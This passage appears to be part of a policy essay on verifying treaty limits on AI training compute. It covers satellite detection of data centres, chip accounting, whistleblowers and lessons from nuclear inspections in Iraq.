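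*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement that periodic on-site audits would be enough to satisfy. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before an expected audit. The convoy in Iraq suggests that this is a serious weakness.

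That version also covers only chips that are exported or already abroad. It could help American officials find chips that had gone missing in Asia, but a Chinese inspector could not use it to learn anything about a data centre in Texas.

### Finding a data centre nobody declared

If the registry is incomplete, inspectors have to look for unregistered data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that inspectors can identify a data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and may need a row of cooling towers, although it fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building is unusual.

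The equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Larch's declared run, on 10,000 chips, is at this limit. Larch could avoid detection by satellite by using 1,000 chips for 520 days, or by dividing the run among ten small sites if it could keep them working together efficiently.

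Electricity records are similarly limited, because a power company can see a load of 10 megawatts, but factories and large hospitals can draw that much too. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw far more. Estimates put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and at 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 chips. Inspectors could investigate every site above 10 megawatts but would struggle to cover every site above 0.1. They would also need the power company's cooperation, which is a problem if the government under inspection owns the company.

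Measuring the pattern of a building's power use over time, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham did in simulations, could help distinguish AI training from a factory, but only if inspectors already know which building to meter.

Public records can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI combined permits and company documents with satellite images to locate data centres holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites. Krawec thinks a shared database of such records is one of the easiest nuclear safeguards tools to copy, because researchers could build it without any government's permission. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and trade announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries for their assigned countries.

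None of these figures allows for deliberate concealment. A government could put chips in an existing factory or underground. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could completely rule out even a hidden site with 100,000 chips, though hiding one would be difficult.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can reveal a hidden site even if it looks ordinary from above. In September 1991, inspectors acting on intelligence went to two buildings in central Baghdad, where staff had left behind papers from the weapons project. When the inspectors refused to give up the papers, Iraqi authorities kept them in the car park for three days and nights. Thorne writes that one progress report described work on a bomb's components, and that payrolls and organisation charts showed the programme was large and well funded.

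A secret AI project would also need engineers to keep the chips running and researchers to design the training, and some of them might have left well-known companies. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers, and two call for monitoring where AI researchers work.

Evidence from informants is independent of the developer's records, but inspectors can't get it on demand. An employee of a secret government project may risk prison by speaking up, and a small site has fewer people who could. Informants can also be mistaken or have a grudge. A tip is therefore most valuable if the treaty lets inspectors follow it up quickly, because the operators may clear out the site if inspectors have to wait three days to enter.

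### What a 1 per cent remainder could train

Inspectors can estimate how much they are missing with a balance like the one for nuclear material:

Unexplained chips = chips made − chips declared and checked − documented losses

Suppose factories have made 20.2 million chips. Inspectors have confirmed 19.6 million in declared data centres, and owners have documented the loss or destruction of 398,000. That leaves 202,000 chips, or 1 per cent. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, like Larch's, their capacity over a year is:

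202,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about 140 times as much as Larch's declared run. The missing chips may be in warehouses or landfill, and they may belong to hundreds of unrelated owners. But the balance can't show where they are or who owns them, and a suspicious government might assume its rival had all of them.

The accuracy required depends on what the treaty forbids. The proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that set a strict limit on training compute put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. At the same speed, reaching these limits in a year would take:

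| Limit | Chips needed | Share of 20.2 million | Size of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 0.0004% | Less than one shipping container |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 0.004% | Cooling like a hospital's |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 0.4% | Large cooling plant, visible by satellite |

Chip accounting could plausibly support the highest limit, but it can't support the lowest on its own, because no worldwide inventory will be accurate to four chips in a million.

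Losses are probably the weakest part of the balance. At one hardware failure every half hour per 100,000 chips, 20.2 million chips would have about 3.5 million failures a year. If owners scrapped a chip after one in 20 failures, they would lose about 177,000 chips a year, nearly as many as the unexplained remainder. A cheat could report working chips as scrap, so inspectors would need to see the dead chips or watch someone destroy them.

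Public information today leaves a much larger gap than 1 per cent. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million. Chip makers' confidential sales records should reduce that number, although the records show who bought a chip, not necessarily where it is now.

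### Why chips are harder to police than uranium

Uranium and AI chips both have civilian uses, but uranium keeps traces of its history. Enrichment changes its composition, and particles can remain in a building long after the equipment is removed, as happened in Iran. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that served customers. Shavit's scheme of storing hashes in chips would leave a trace, but only on chips with the right firmware.

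A trained model is also much easier to hide than plutonium. Inspectors can seize plutonium and weigh it, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another. If inspectors find a secret data centre after the training run has ended, they can remove the chips but can't be sure of removing the model. They therefore have to find the data centre before the run ends, which might give them only weeks.

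Physics keeps the amount of material needed for a bomb roughly constant, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, which is Nesov's guess for pretraining in 2026, a run that takes 79,000 chips today would take about 8,800 in two years, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as compute requirements drop, the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of verification. Factory counts should stay reliable for longer, since inspectors can track chips one by one.

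Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, but Iraq's nuclear programme is a reason to be careful about excluding them. Iraq relied mainly on an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned as inefficient decades earlier, and Thorne warns inspectors not to dismiss a route because it looks obsolete. A government that can't get the best chips might similarly accept a slow, wasteful training run on hardware that nobody is counting.

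### How much certainty is enough

No combination of these methods will prove that a country has no hidden compute, so governments must decide how much inspection to accept, as they did in the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) uses this dispute in *Proving the Negative* to warn that the problems of verification can make each other worse. Inspections that provide more assurance can also expose military or commercial secrets, but restricting them leaves more doubt. Better AI tools help inspectors detect cheating, but also help them infer things they weren't supposed to learn. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use any remaining doubt to demand more inspections.

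To reduce the share of chips they cannot account for from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, inspectors would probably have to enter military and intelligence data centres, which governments are least willing to open.

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. The purpose would be to avoid surprises, and neither country would have to stop training. The joint body would compare records from the chips with inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. But Daley acknowledges that a country has little reason to join if it expects a lead in AI to become permanent.

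In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case planning. American planners feared a Soviet first strike throughout the Cold War. Fears of a rogue superintelligence, or of a rival crossing some threshold first, could influence AI policy in a similar way. Panda also separates two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers often confuse. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check limits they have agreed with each other. Arms control verification has ranged from very intrusive inspections to a network of remote sensors. Panda writes that the main obstacles to both kinds have been political.

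This is a good argument against rejecting every agreement that leaves some compute unverified. An agreement might reduce the share of a rival's compute that each government has to guess at from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. That could be a large improvement for Daley's warning agreement, even if a few small runs went undeclared.

The argument is weaker for a ban that 79 hidden chips could break. Supporters of such a ban may think that one violation could be catastrophic, in which case they most need to prevent the worst case. They would need either much better detection than anyone has demonstrated or evidence that a run of that size isn't dangerous. If they are right about the danger, the same few chips would be just as dangerous without a treaty, and harder to find.
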